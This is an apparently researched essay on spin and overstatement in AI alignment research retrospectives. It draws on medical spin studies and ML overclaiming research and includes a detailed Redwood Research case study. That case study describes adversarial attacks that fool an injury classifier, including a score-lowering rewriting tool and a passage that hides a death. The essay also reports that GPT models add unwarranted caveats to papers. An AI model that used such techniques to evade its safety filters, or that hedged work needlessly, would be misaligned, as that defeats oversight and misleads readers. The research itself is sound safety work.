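# Spin, pivot narratives and performative humility in alignment research retrospectives

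## What research retrospectives are and who reads them

A research retrospective is an account that researchers publish of their own project, covering what they tried, what happened and what they concluded. Retrospectives are common in AI alignment research, the field that tries to make powerful AI systems act in line with human values, and for some projects a retrospective is the only public record of how the work ended. The people who write them have the most to gain or lose from how the project is judged, so readers who want to learn from a failed project have to work out how much of the failure the retrospective reports.

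This matters more because outsiders mostly can't judge alignment research for themselves. The field has no agreed measure of progress, partly because the systems that most worry researchers are more capable than today's and can't yet be tested. *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning roughly that its researchers have not settled on shared problems and methods. It added that even the difficulty of the problem is unknown, or at least not agreed on. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An Alignment Journal*, still described the field's foundational work as often difficult to evaluate.

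Much of the work also skips peer review. Machine learning conferences accept more safety papers than they used to, but a great deal of alignment research appears only as reports and forum posts, and retrospectives almost always do. MacKinlay and Riedel are setting up the Alignment Journal to fill part of this gap. In their plans for it they call the feedback on informally reviewed work "extremely uneven and illegible", with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular pieces. (Founders of a journal have a reason to find the alternatives wanting, though they do credit the forums with speed.)

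The new Alignment Journal probably won't change much for retrospectives. Its editors want more negative results, and they require authors to state each caveat as prominently as its seriousness warrants, in the abstract if necessary. But they also want each submission to make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were removed, and an account of how one team's project went would rarely meet that standard. Retrospectives therefore reach readers without peer review, and their authors alone decide which numbers to include.

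### The forums and their votes

Three connected websites carry most of these posts. LessWrong is a community site about reasoning and decision-making that has become a main venue for writing on AI risk. The LessWrong team also runs the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 and is much more selective. In 2021, about 50 to 100 members could post there without review, while everyone else had to submit posts for a decision within three days. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the third site, the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), for a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and act on them. Charities and AI safety organisations both report there.

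Readers on all three sites vote posts and comments up or down, and the net total is the item's karma. Posts with more karma stay visible for longer, and authors accumulate karma from what they write. Some votes count more than others. On the scale that jimrandomh and other users wrote up for LessWrong, an ordinary vote counts for one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong vote (click and hold) starts at one point for a newcomer and rises to 6 points at 1,000 karma, 9 at 10,000 and a maximum of 16 at 500,000. A score of 180 could come from 180 newcomers casting ordinary votes or from twenty established users casting 9-point strong votes, so the score alone does not show how many people liked a post.

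EA Forum users disagree about whether this weighting is healthy. In the discussion *Vote power should scale with karma*, one user thought the gap between a new user's strong vote (2 points) and a veteran's (8 points) was too large, because a couple of heavy downvotes can bury a reasonable comment. Another defended the system as helping to make moderation sustainable, and usually agreed with the crowd when it pushed a post below zero. These are anecdotes, but they are relevant to retrospectives because a few strong votes could bury a comment that points out a missing result.

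Karma also doesn't measure accuracy. According to the EA Forum's user manual, an ordinary upvote on a comment means that the voter appreciates it and thinks more people should see it. A second vote, for agreement or disagreement, affects neither the comment's visibility nor its author's karma. Neither vote requires the voter to have checked a figure. Someone can reasonably upvote a retrospective because it seemed brave to publish it, so the resulting score is weak evidence that the account is complete.

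Comments are the better check. Anyone who knows the project can reply under the post, and the author can answer or correct the text. How well this works depends on who comments. The outgoing head of the EA Forum wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) that drama drives the most engagement and produces the worst comment sections, and that she no longer trusted the community to correct itself well. If she is right, an overstated number in a post that causes no drama may draw no comments.

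The figures on LessWrong partly fit this. A retrospective by the AI safety company Conjecture on its first eight months has 180 points and nine comments. The post-mortem of RAISE, a project to teach AI safety, has 161 points and twelve comments, and a post on the lessons of running Refine, a programme for new alignment researchers, has 108 points and five comments. Many readers approved of these posts, but very few discussed them. Other retrospectives drew more discussion, with 110 comments on a post-mortem of the explanation website Arbital and 67 on a researcher's look back on an alignment PhD. Comment counts don't measure quality, but a high score with only a handful of comments is not good evidence that experts have checked the details.

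Objections to a post can also appear on a different copy of it. Everything on the Alignment Forum is automatically copied to LessWrong, but a non-member's comment on LessWrong reaches the Alignment Forum only if a member or administrator promotes it. Authors can also publish the same text on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, in which case later edits carry over to the copy but the comment sections stay separate. A reader who wants the criticism along with the post should check every copy, starting with LessWrong's.

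### Updates, retrospectives, post-mortems and strategy announcements

The Alignment Forum and the EA Forum each collect retrospectives under a tag. On the Alignment Forum, *Postmortems & Retrospectives*, by Bloom, Sotala and Ravid, defines such a post as one that looks back on past actions, covers what went well and what didn't, gives the cause of any failures, and evaluates the choices and the thinking that led to them. The EA Forum's tag page, *Postmortems and retrospectives*, has nearly the same wording and adds that authors may discuss whether, and how, anyone should run a similar project again. Both pages describe publishing these accounts as "prosocial", so an author earns some credit for publishing before anyone has read the post.

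Bloom and colleagues say that a post about a change in general beliefs, with no reflection on specific actions, belongs under a different tag, "Updated Beliefs". This distinction becomes important when a team changes direction. If a team writes only that it no longer expects some method to work, it is describing a change of belief. The post becomes a retrospective when the team also reviews what it did while it held the old belief, what came of it, and whether it could have known better at the time.

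Four kinds of post are easy to confuse, but each should tell the reader something different. A progress update covers what a team did over some period, normally while the work is still going on, and can reasonably leave the verdict open. A strategy announcement explains what the team will do next and why. A retrospective looks back at past work and judges it. A post-mortem is a retrospective on a project that failed or ended, so it also has to explain the failure or ending. One reply to matto's question *How do you do post mortems?* (2023) recommends a plain and narrow description of the event, a timeline, an account of what was lost, and perhaps a comparison with what should have happened. The comparison is probably the easiest of these to leave out, because readers who never knew the target won't notice its absence.

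Titles are a poor guide to which kind a post is. LessWrong's *Postmortems & Retrospectives* list includes a "Retrospective" on the failed start-up AISafety.com, which is a post-mortem by any ordinary standard, and a "Team Update" in which LessWrong's staff explained why they had spent a quarter optimising for karma. It also includes impact reports by training programmes, notes on winter solstice gatherings and an account of nutritional testing in an office. Mixed posts cause more trouble than mislabelled ones. When a team announces a new strategy and gives the old one two paragraphs, those paragraphs are a small retrospective inside a post with another purpose. If they judge the old work ("we learned a great deal", say, or "the approach was promising but slow"), a reader can fairly ask what the judgement rests on, though it would be unfair to fault a pure strategy announcement for lacking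 the old experiment's data.

### Three audiences for one post

Other researchers read a retrospective to decide what to work on. They value the technical account of what the team tried, how badly it went, and whether the idea or the execution was at fault. A group about to spend a year on a similar method would want the numbers, including the embarrassing ones.

Funders read with a different question, which is whether these people should get more money. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, now also runs Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors and hired evaluators divide up grants, and it has decided its first round. The round was expected to pay out about $20 million, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, who served as one of the evaluators. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who launched the platform, on the difficulty of the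 job: applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation adversarial, and the information about them lies scattered across the internet. Habryka was advertising a remedy for this problem, so some discount is in order, but the incentive is real whatever one thinks of the remedy. The application form has only four required questions. An evaluator who wants to know more has good reason to read what the applicant has already published, and a retrospective is an obvious place to look. (None of this means that karma decides grants, and nothing in either account of the platform suggests it.)

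Mowshowitz expects a lot of new funding from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Some of these new donors will know the field well. Others will rely on written accounts that they can't easily check, so the quality of disclosure matters most for them.

Job applicants also read retrospectives, to learn what an organisation is like to work for. A recruitment notice in *Open Thread 445* (2026), a bulletin on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows how candour can appeal to them. Resolution, a new AI safety organisation that had raised $160 million, was looking for a chief operating officer whose work would include finding out how to sustain "a culture of celebrating negative research results". The sentiment is good and may be entirely sincere, but it is also part of a job advertisement.

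A single sentence can serve all three groups. Suppose a team writes, "We stopped the project after six months because the method did not work well enough." A researcher learns that the method is harder than it looked, a funder that the team is willing to stop a failing project, and an applicant that the managers admit mistakes. All three readings can be correct, and the sentence both informs readers and advertises the team. But the audiences may want different amounts of detail. Researchers and careful funders want to know how far the method fell short, but that figure may hurt the team's standing with a funder who reads in a hurry. An author who leaves it out loses much of the information while keeping nearly all of the advertising value.

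Three problems occur in research retrospectives often enough to have names. Spin is reporting, intentional or not, that makes a result look better than the data support. A pivot narrative presents a failed line of work mainly as a step towards the next one. Performative humility is a display of modesty or self-criticism that discloses no specific error and commits the author to nothing.

### Why judge the text and leave the motives alone

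The terms "spin", "pivot narrative" and "performative humility" work better as descriptions of a text than as the accusations they sound like. Readers can check whether a post gives the size of an effect, names the decision that went wrong, or links to the data. They can't tell from a vague paragraph whether the author was protecting a reputation, protecting a former colleague, or just tired and hurrying to publish.

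A sincere retrospective can still mislead. People who have spent two years on a project tend to remember its good results, and they can overstate those results without meaning to. Their good faith doesn't help a reader who relied on the overstatement. Similarly, a team may publish its worst numbers because it expects admiration for doing so, but those numbers are just as useful to readers whatever the motive.

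A team's motives matter somewhat to a funder, who has to predict how the team will behave next time. But the funder mostly needs to predict whether the next report will contain the bad results, and the contents of the last report are direct evidence of that. A guess about the author's character adds little and is much easier to get wrong. The fair way to judge a retrospective is therefore by the errors and weak results it discloses that readers could not check or use before.

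## Spin: how it is defined and measured

Medical researchers gave spin its most precise definition, because the format of a clinical trial makes it fairly easy to catch. Before a trial starts, the researchers should name a primary outcome, the one measure that will decide whether the treatment worked, such as five-year survival. At the end, they compare treated patients with a control group on that measure. If chance could easily explain the difference, the result is "statistically nonsignificant", and the trial has failed to show a benefit. Readers can then check the researchers' conclusions against the measure chosen in advance.

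### How common spin is in trial reports

In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron and colleagues (2010) checked a sample of published trials for spin. They defined spin as reporting strategies, "whatever their motive", that highlight a benefit despite a nonsignificant primary outcome or distract the reader from the nonsignificant result.

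The researchers began with 616 reports of randomised trials (which assign patients to treatments by chance) published in December 2006. They kept the 72 that clearly identified a primary outcome and found a nonsignificant result for it. Two readers then assessed each one using a standardised form.

| Part of the report | Reports with spin, out of 72 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 13 | 18% |
| Abstract: results | 27 | 38% |
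| Abstract: conclusions | 42 | 58% |
| Main text: results | 21 | 29% |
| Main text: discussion | 31 | 43% |
| Main text: conclusions | 36 | 50% |

Conclusions contained more spin than results sections, probably because authors have less freedom when reporting numbers than when interpreting them. People who read only the end of the abstract therefore see the part where spin is more common.

The 58% figure applies only to trials that missed their primary outcome, and because it comes from just 72 reports, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 46% and 70%. Later work on other specialties has found similar rates. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, a study of allergy and immunology trials with nonsignificant outcomes, found spin in 35 of 66 reports (53%). Its raters agreed well but not perfectly, with a kappa of 0.67 (1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so some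 cases come down to judgement even with a stated outcome and trained raters.

### Ten classes of spin, and what they look like in a retrospective

*Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, a study of acupuncture trials, lists ten classes of spin taken from Boutron's classification. All ten have counterparts in research retrospectives. Suppose an AI safety team announces that its new training method will make a chatbot produce fewer false statements than standard training does. A year later, the team compares the two methods and finds no significant difference. The right-hand column contains invented sentences, each of which could appear in that team's retrospective.

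| Class of spin in trial reports | Counterpart in the retrospective |
|---|---|
| Claiming a benefit without considering the primary result | "Our method makes chatbots more honest." |
| Reading "no significant difference" as "works equally well" | "Our method is as good as standard training." |
| Reporting only the significant results | "The new model's answers were clearer and a fifth shorter." |
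| Admitting the primary result, then stressing other significant results | "False statements did not fall measurably, but users strongly preferred the new answers." |
| Admitting the primary result, then stressing a benefit anyway | "The drop in false statements was not significant, but the method clearly helps." |
| Comparing the treated group only with its own earlier state | "Our model made a third fewer false statements in December than in January." |
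| Presenting a nonsignificant subgroup result as a benefit | "The method shows real promise on medical questions." |
| Switching to another objective | "The project proved that a small team can build a good honesty test." |
| Borrowing the control group of another study | "Our model made fewer false statements than the untrained model in another lab's paper." |
| Recommending the treatment anyway | "We encourage developers to try the method in their next training run." |

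The "works equally well" class of spin is probably the most harmful, because it sounds modest. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints an example from a breast cancer trial with 400 patients. The primary outcome was the time until the disease progressed, and the two drugs did not differ significantly on it. The trial report described the new drug as "at least as effective" as the old one. But the confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran from a 26% lower rate of progression to a 14% higher one. Because the trial couldn't rule out a 14% higher rate, it didn't show that the new drug was at least as good. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to exclude anything larger. Similarly, a team whose test was too small to detect an improvement can't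 claim to have matched standard training.

Another abstract in the same collection replaces the main result with a better-looking one. The trial tested whether an added procedure helped doctors find precancerous changes of the cervix. Doctors found them in 21.8% of all women with the procedure and 19.9% without it, a nonsignificant difference. The original abstract stressed the women with mildly abnormal test results, for whom the figures were 14.4% and 11.4%, and called the increase "clinically meaningful".

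Two of the ten classes apply to authors who admit that the primary result was nonsignificant. Counting these as spin may seem strict, since a team that has plainly reported a failure should be free to mention what else it found. They are at least the mildest forms, because a reader who has been told that false statements did not fall can discount the finding about happy users.

### What spin does to readers

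*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014) describes a randomised trial of whether spin misleads expert readers. The researchers took 30 abstracts of cancer trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes and spin in the conclusions, and wrote a second version of each without the spin. They kept the two versions within 25 words of each other in length and hid the treatment names in both. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, 150 with spin and 150 without. The clinicians had experience writing trial reports, conducting trials or reviewing grants, and none of them knew what the study was testing.

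Clinicians who read a version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those who read a version without it. This effect is small, and the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large (confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The clinicians who read the spin also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article. They seem to have noticed a problem and still thought better of the treatment. Ratings of the study's importance and of the need for another trial did not differ significantly between the versions, but spin may still have affected them.

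The rewriting may have slightly inflated the effect. In the breast cancer example, the version without spin concluded that the new drug "was not more effective" than the old one, but the trial had only failed to show that it was more effective. If other rewrites overstated the result in the same way, part of the 0.71-point effect came from versions without spin that were slightly too negative.

*Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories*, by the same group, found a stronger effect on patients and caregivers, who rated the treatment's benefit 1.7 to 2.3 points higher when the story contained spin. The two sets of numbers aren't strictly comparable, because these trials used news stories rather than abstracts. But the difference is in the expected direction and suggests that donors new to alignment would be easier to mislead with a spun retrospective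 than researchers in the field.

Some of those donors will ask a language model for a summary, which may not help. Yun and colleagues gave the 2014 abstracts to 22 models and asked whether each abstract contained spin. Mean accuracy was 0.67, against 0.50 for guessing, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 0.97. The researchers also asked the models the questions the clinicians had answered. Spin raised the models' ratings of the treatment's benefit by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians. All 22 models were more susceptible than the clinicians, even those that were good at detecting spin when asked. The spin also carried over into the models' plain-language summaries.

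When models were asked to look for spin before rating the treatment, the effect of spin on their ratings fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The gap between recognising spin and resisting it may also have shrunk, but finding out would require rerunning the experiment. Until then, a reader who wants a model's help with a retrospective should ask it explicitly whether the conclusions go beyond the results.

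*Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (2026) used a model's mistakes to locate spin. GPT models were asked whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome, first from the abstract's conclusions alone and then from the whole abstract. The best model, GPT-o1, misclassified ten failed trials as successes from the conclusions alone, but classified them correctly from the whole abstract. Six of the ten conclusions left out the primary outcome. One reported an improvement in a subgroup, and another mixed primary and secondary outcomes without labelling them. The last two were false alarms, in which the model had confused the new treatment with the control. Ten out of 104 failed trials is far below Boutron's 58%, partly because the method catches only conclusions that hide the failure completely, and partly because the sample came from seven leading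 journals.

### Lying, optimism, reinterpretation and unpublished work

Spin doesn't require a false statement. Every figure in the breast cancer abstract may be correct, and the authors may have believed their conclusion. Lying means asserting something one knows to be untrue, so critics who treat spin as lying make a much more serious accusation than they can usually support. They also give the author an easy defence ("everything we wrote was true") that doesn't answer the complaint.

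Optimism about a method's future becomes spin when it takes the place of the result. A team can avoid this by writing, "The method failed our test, and we still think a larger version has a 30% chance of working." Readers may find that figure too high, but they know the test failed and can form their own estimate. If the team writes instead that "early results suggest that a larger version will succeed", readers don't learn about the failure.

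Honest reinterpretation is harder to separate from spin, since both give a result a meaning its authors did not plan. Suppose the chatbot team discovers halfway through the project that its test counted jokes as false statements. Switching to a better test is good research practice. A candid account would still report the score on the old test, explain what was wrong with that test, and say that the team switched after seeing some results. Readers could then judge whether the old test was broken or only inconvenient. If the retrospective gives just the new score, they can't tell whether the team was correcting a flaw or looking for a better score, and an honest team loses the credit it deserves.

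With selective publication, the reader never sees the bad result. A team may run five experiments and publish two, or drop a measure from the write-up. The acupuncture study treats this separately from spin, as outcome reporting bias, which is useful because the two need different checks. A careful reader can often find spin by comparing a post's conclusions with its own results section, but finding a missing experiment takes a source outside the post, such as a trial registration, an earlier announcement or a former team member. A retrospective can therefore be free of spin and still leave out the most important failure.

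### When no one stated a target in advance

The obvious objection to using the concept of spin outside medicine is that it presupposes a primary outcome, and most alignment research is exploratory. A team trains a model, notices something odd, follows it up, and may end the year with a finding on a question nobody was asking at the start. If the team then emphasises what worked, it is emphasising what it discovered, and calling that spin would fault the team for not running a clinical trial.

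*'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu et al., 2017) reviewed 35 reports on spin and found that investigators defined it differently for different kinds of study. In trials, it usually meant interpreting a nonsignificant result favourably. In observational studies, where researchers do not assign treatments, it usually meant claiming cause and effect when the design could show only an association.

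But the same variety weakens the objection, because some investigators have looked for spin without a failed primary outcome. Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues (2013), in *"Spin" in wound care research*, deliberately included trials that had no clearly specified primary outcome. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* reviewed studies that used machine learning to make predictions about cancer. This case is closer to alignment research, because the studies reported no registrations or protocols and the reviewers had no plan to compare the results with. They instead checked whether the results matched the methods section of the same paper. This is a weaker test, since an author can rewrite a methods section after the results are in, but it still catches some mismatches.

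Alignment teams also state targets more often than the objection suggests. They usually have to say what success would look like when they write grant proposals, announce projects or recruit staff. Redwood Research, for example, publicly announced a goal for its injury classifier, a filter meant to stop a story-writing model from describing people getting hurt. A goal announced this way can serve much the same purpose as a primary outcome.

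Comparing a retrospective with the project's original goals can't settle every case of suspected spin. Grant proposals are often private, and an applicant may describe a hoped-for result with more confidence than anyone on the team feels. Many announced goals are also too vague for a team to clearly fail at ("improve our understanding of how models represent goals"), and a good team will drop a bad target early. A critic who has a dated and specific target can fairly complain that a retrospective replaced it with something easier. Without one, the critic can still complain if the conclusions go further than the retrospective's own evidence. If neither applies, the team has done exploratory work, and the remaining question is whether it said so. If a team tried twenty things and one worked, saying that gives readers what they need, while "We set out to test this, and it worked" would be spin.

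### Overstatement in machine-learning papers

Machine learning has no equivalent of Boutron's 58%, but several groups have recently measured parts of the problem. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares a paper's claims with the evidence in the same paper, so it doesn't need a target stated in advance. James and colleagues took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. Eight language models searched the rest of each paper for supporting evidence and scored every claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). When the team rewrote one claim at several strengths and kept the evidence fixed, a version beginning "we formally prove" scored 0.85 and one beginning "our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The scores agreed fairly well with those of two human experts, though the experts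 rated only 30 claims. The work shows that overstatement can be measured in exploratory research, but it doesn't establish how common overstatement is.

The best numbers concern the claim that a model is "state of the art", meaning better than all its rivals. The phrase often appears in more than 30% of abstracts at major AI conferences. The claim usually rests on the highest average score over a set of tasks, and Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, tested how well such an average supports it. For pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards, Oh checked whether the leader won on more than 60% of the tasks, whether its lead was more than negligible compared with the variation between tasks, and whether it would keep the lead with up to a fifth of the tasks removed. The leader failed at least one check in more than half of the comparisons.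 The failure rate was 39% on the language-model benchmark MMLU and 75% on one forecasting benchmark.

This is close to the problem in medical research of basing a conclusion on the one favourable number. However, Oh analysed leaderboards, not what researchers wrote about them. The result shows how often a claim of broad superiority would lack support, but some researchers with a fragile lead may have described it accurately.

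Other researchers have measured tone. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) found that sensational words in NeurIPS abstracts rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words between 2015 and 2024. A word count can't separate hype from justified excitement, and the field had a lot to be excited about in those years. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) addressed this problem by having a language model write 30 new abstracts for each of 8,485 ICLR submissions, using the same methods and results but styles from very cautious to visionary. They then ranked the real abstract among the 30, so strong results alone shouldn't raise a paper's score. Scores rose sharply after 2023, which they attribute largely to authors writing with AI assistance. Papers with bolder framing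 also collected more citations, even after the researchers controlled for reviewers' ratings.

AI assistance can also add unwarranted caveats. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from papers written before ChatGPT existed. When asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, recent GPT models added qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported, and GPT-6-astra added the most. Two PhD students checked GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers and found that most of the claims it withdrew outright were overstated or were untested explanations. But of 60 added qualifications that the students checked (36 of them by GPT-6-astra), both judged 36 redundant and 16 warranted. AI reviewers gave lower scores when Liao and colleagues removed the qualifications, so an author who tests drafts on such a reviewer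 has a reason to keep them. If a team revised its retrospective this way, the number of caveats in it is poor evidence of how carefully the team weighed its results.

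## Redwood Research's injury classifier: an overstated result and its correction

The clearest documented case of spin in an alignment post comes from Redwood Research, a non-profit that started work in 2021, because the team later criticised its own post. In May 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) described a filter for violent text, and Redwood presented the results to alignment researchers in a blog post. In September, Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* under his username, dmz (2022). He wrote that the first post's tone had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of what it had accomplished.

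### A filter for violent fan fiction

Redwood wanted practice at preventing rare disasters. An AI system that almost always behaves well could still do something catastrophic once, and ordinary training may never expose that failure. The team studied a harmless version of this problem. Its system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which nobody got hurt. Injuries stood in for catastrophes, mainly because non-experts can recognise them and small models can learn the task reasonably well.

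A language model, the generator, proposed a sentence, and a smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the sentence introduced an injury or made an earlier one worse. If the estimate was above a threshold, which the team set at around 0.2%, the system discarded the sentence and the generator tried again. Although the filter rejected more than half of the generator's proposals, human raters liked the surviving sentences almost as much as unfiltered ones.

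Redwood used adversarial training to try to catch the injuries that the classifier still missed. People search for inputs that a model gets wrong, researchers add those inputs to the training data with the right labels, and people repeat the search on the retrained model. Redwood's contractors first wrote deceptive passages by hand. The team then had the language model GPT-3 paraphrase them, and finally gave the contractors a rewriting tool. A contractor would start from a violent passage, click on a word, and see a list of replacements sorted by how far each would lower the classifier's score. The contractor was trying to get the classifier to score the passage as safe even though someone still got hurt in it. The three methods produced about 19,000 training examples.

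Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* also introduced the project to readers outside the field, most of whom would have had to rely on Redwood's own description of how well the filter worked.

### The claims and the measurements

The May post contained four claims about results that look different once the measurements stand next to them.

| Claim in the May 2022 post | What the team had measured |
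|---|---|
| Filtered text contains an injury about 0.003% of the time, down from 2.5% | The classifier reached this rate before any adversarial training |
| The rate is 0.002% after adversarial training | The classifiers before and after each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries |
| Adversarial training makes classifiers "significantly harder to break" | Contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes per failure instead of 13 |
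| Finding failures with the tool is about 1,000 times cheaper | The comparison was with random sampling, and not with contractors who lacked the tool |

The biggest improvement, from 2.5% to 0.003%, came from an ordinary classifier with a very cautious threshold, so it is not evidence for adversarial training. The team explained this correctly, but some readers still misunderstood. One commenter praised Redwood for cutting failures by three orders of magnitude. Another reader saw the effect of adversarial training described as a doubling and asked whether it wasn't three orders of magnitude.

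The team properly qualified the second claim, writing that the error bars were large and that adversarial training had not helped on ordinary text. Ziegler and colleagues put the plausible range at 0 to 0.007% for the first classifier and 0 to 0.0056% for the last, and thought that even these ranges were probably too narrow. With so few misses, the test had little chance of detecting an improvement. If adversarial training had halved the true failure rate, the expected number of missed injuries would have fallen from two to one.

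That leaves one main piece of evidence that adversarial training worked: the time needed to break the classifier with the tool doubled from 13 to 26 minutes. The improvement is real but small for a project about near-perfect reliability. By the post's estimate, 13 minutes of a contractor's time cost about $8, so someone with the tool could still break the final classifier for about $16.

The 1,000-fold saving was the weakest claim. The team reasoned that finding one sentence the classifier wrongly passed would mean labeling about 30,000 random sentences, at a cost of roughly $10,000, whereas a contractor with the tool could produce one for $8. But nobody looking for failures would sample at random. As a commenter pointed out, contractors without the tool would also find failures far more often than 0.003% of the time, so most of the saving could have come from having a person try to fool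 the classifier. Redwood agreed and reported that in a direct comparison the tools made contractors about twice as fast.

The paper was more careful than the post. Its abstract claims better robustness only "to the adversarial attacks that we trained on", and the text describes the work as exploratory. The appendix reports several mistakes, including a miscommunication that left people labelling the test data without an "Unsure" option, so many borderline passages counted as injuries. In the post, the team presented the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only appears to share its developers' goals, but a doubled attack time gives very little support for that claim.

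### "Did this whole thing actually work?"

Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong, asked this question in the comments. He accepted that the filter had greatly reduced injuries in random samples, which he had always thought likely. But he cared about how hard it would be for a person to find a failure, and the team had only doubled the effort that took. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough to make failures impossible to find without help. He thought several successive doublings might add up to real safety, but that the first was probably the easiest. He was therefore tempted to say that the techniques had not substantially increased robustness.

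Habryka called the difficulty of finding a failure his "primary outcome variable", and he checked the post against it much as Boutron's readers had checked trial reports. The post already gave the 13- and 26-minute figures but did not compare that doubling with the project's goal. A commentary written during the project had given zero missed injuries as the ideal, so Habryka did not invent the standard afterwards.

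The reply from Redwood's side was friendly, and its author conceded a good deal. They wished the post had included more of an answer, had "100%" been hoping for more, and thought the team still had a long way to go. Later work makes it possible to check several guesses in the reply.

One was that the rewriting tool sped up attacks by "something like 10x". The author admitted that the team had not measured this rigorously. The paper's evidence came from a single contractor, who found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool's word suggestions and only one in three and a half hours without them. A ratio that depends on one success could easily be off by a large factor. Ziegler and colleagues called the experiment informal but still listed the tenfold figure among their main contributions. The later comparison gave a factor of two, at least for the fairly weak failures that contractors tended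 to find.

Another guess was that someone without the tools would need at least several hours to find a clear failure in the final classifier, though nobody had tried. Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, later found a severe failure in about 40 minutes using the tools. This doesn't refute the guess, which was about working without them, but it makes the description of the classifier as "quite robust in an absolute sense" harder to accept. Someone who had worked on the project and attacked both systems later reported that a comparable classifier from Meta took about ten minutes to defeat by hand, while Redwood's had required the tools. So Redwood's classifier may well have been robust by the standards of the time and still far from what the project needed.

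Later evidence best supported what the reply said about the model's limits. Its author suspected that 4,900 tool-assisted examples were too few for a classifier with about 300 million parameters, and the follow-up experiments supported this.

### The September correction

The September post opens with the original aim of building a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury. "Alas, we fell well short of that target," dmz wrote. Injuries still appeared in random samples, and adversarial training had not made them less frequent or removed the most blatant failures. The first two paragraphs give readers both the target and the result, which Habryka had to compare for himself in May.

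The post also reports new experiments, which made the project look worse. The team tested the classifier on tool-assisted passages that it had not been trained on. It rated more than 99% of the test passages as probably harmless (a score below 50%), though contractors had labelled most passages of this kind as injuries. The filter rejected anything scoring above roughly 0.2%, so it would not necessarily have let 99% of the passages through. Still, the result shows that the classifier had barely learned to recognise the injuries in its adversarial examples, and that the filter depended on a very low threshold to catch any of them.

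The severe failure Thomas found was a passage he wrote that described a pleasant scene among flowers and then said "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass the real filter. An appendix to the paper has a similar passage about an exploding heart, which a researcher took about an hour to find. In the comments on the September post, Quintin Pope showed that GPT-3 could recognise the death if asked to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, since he had written the passage to fool a different model, and that the real test was how easily the same tools could break whichever model people wanted to trust.

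dmz then gave three explanations, labelled "informed speculation", for why the method had not worked better. The first was that the team had told contractors to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote passages in which the injury was barely there, such as a remark implying that someone had cut a throat the day before. The classifier therefore never trained on anything like the exploding eyes, and dmz blamed the instructions, not the contractors.

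The second explanation casts doubt on the main positive result. The team had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final version of the tools, and many contractors kept reusing a few tricks. dmz suspected that much of the measured gain in robustness came from the classifier learning to recognize these tool-written passages, without getting better at spotting injuries elsewhere. If so, even the doubling from 13 to 26 minutes overstated what adversarial training had achieved. dmz could easily have left this point out, since no critic in the comments had forced it.

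The third explanation is the choice of task. A classifier could fail because it didn't understand that a sentence described an injury. A bigger model would fix many such failures, but researchers would learn little about alignment from that. The catastrophes that worry alignment researchers require skill, for example to hack into a data centre and feed the operators false information, so the team would have preferred a task that only a capable model could fail. This criticism of the project's design would have applied even if the results had been good.

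Redwood also put a notice at the top of the May post, saying that its tone had been overly positive "considering our somewhat weak results" and linking to the September post. In a second notice, above a section on conceptual questions, the team says it no longer fully stands by its claims there. Anyone who finds the old post will therefore see that the team has changed its mind, but the notice about tone doesn't specify which claims to distrust. The 1,000-fold saving is still in the text without a correction next to it. The September post gives the new factor of two but not the old figure, so readers have to compare the two posts or find the exchange in the comments.

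Judging by votes, the correction seems to have reached about as large an audience as the original post (143 points to 142). In a later review, Habryka praised it for not "doubling down" on positive framing, and thought that Redwood had made no similar errors since. His view deserves some weight because he had been the sharpest critic of the original post, but slightly less because he gave detailed feedback on a draft of the correction.

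### The softening that remained

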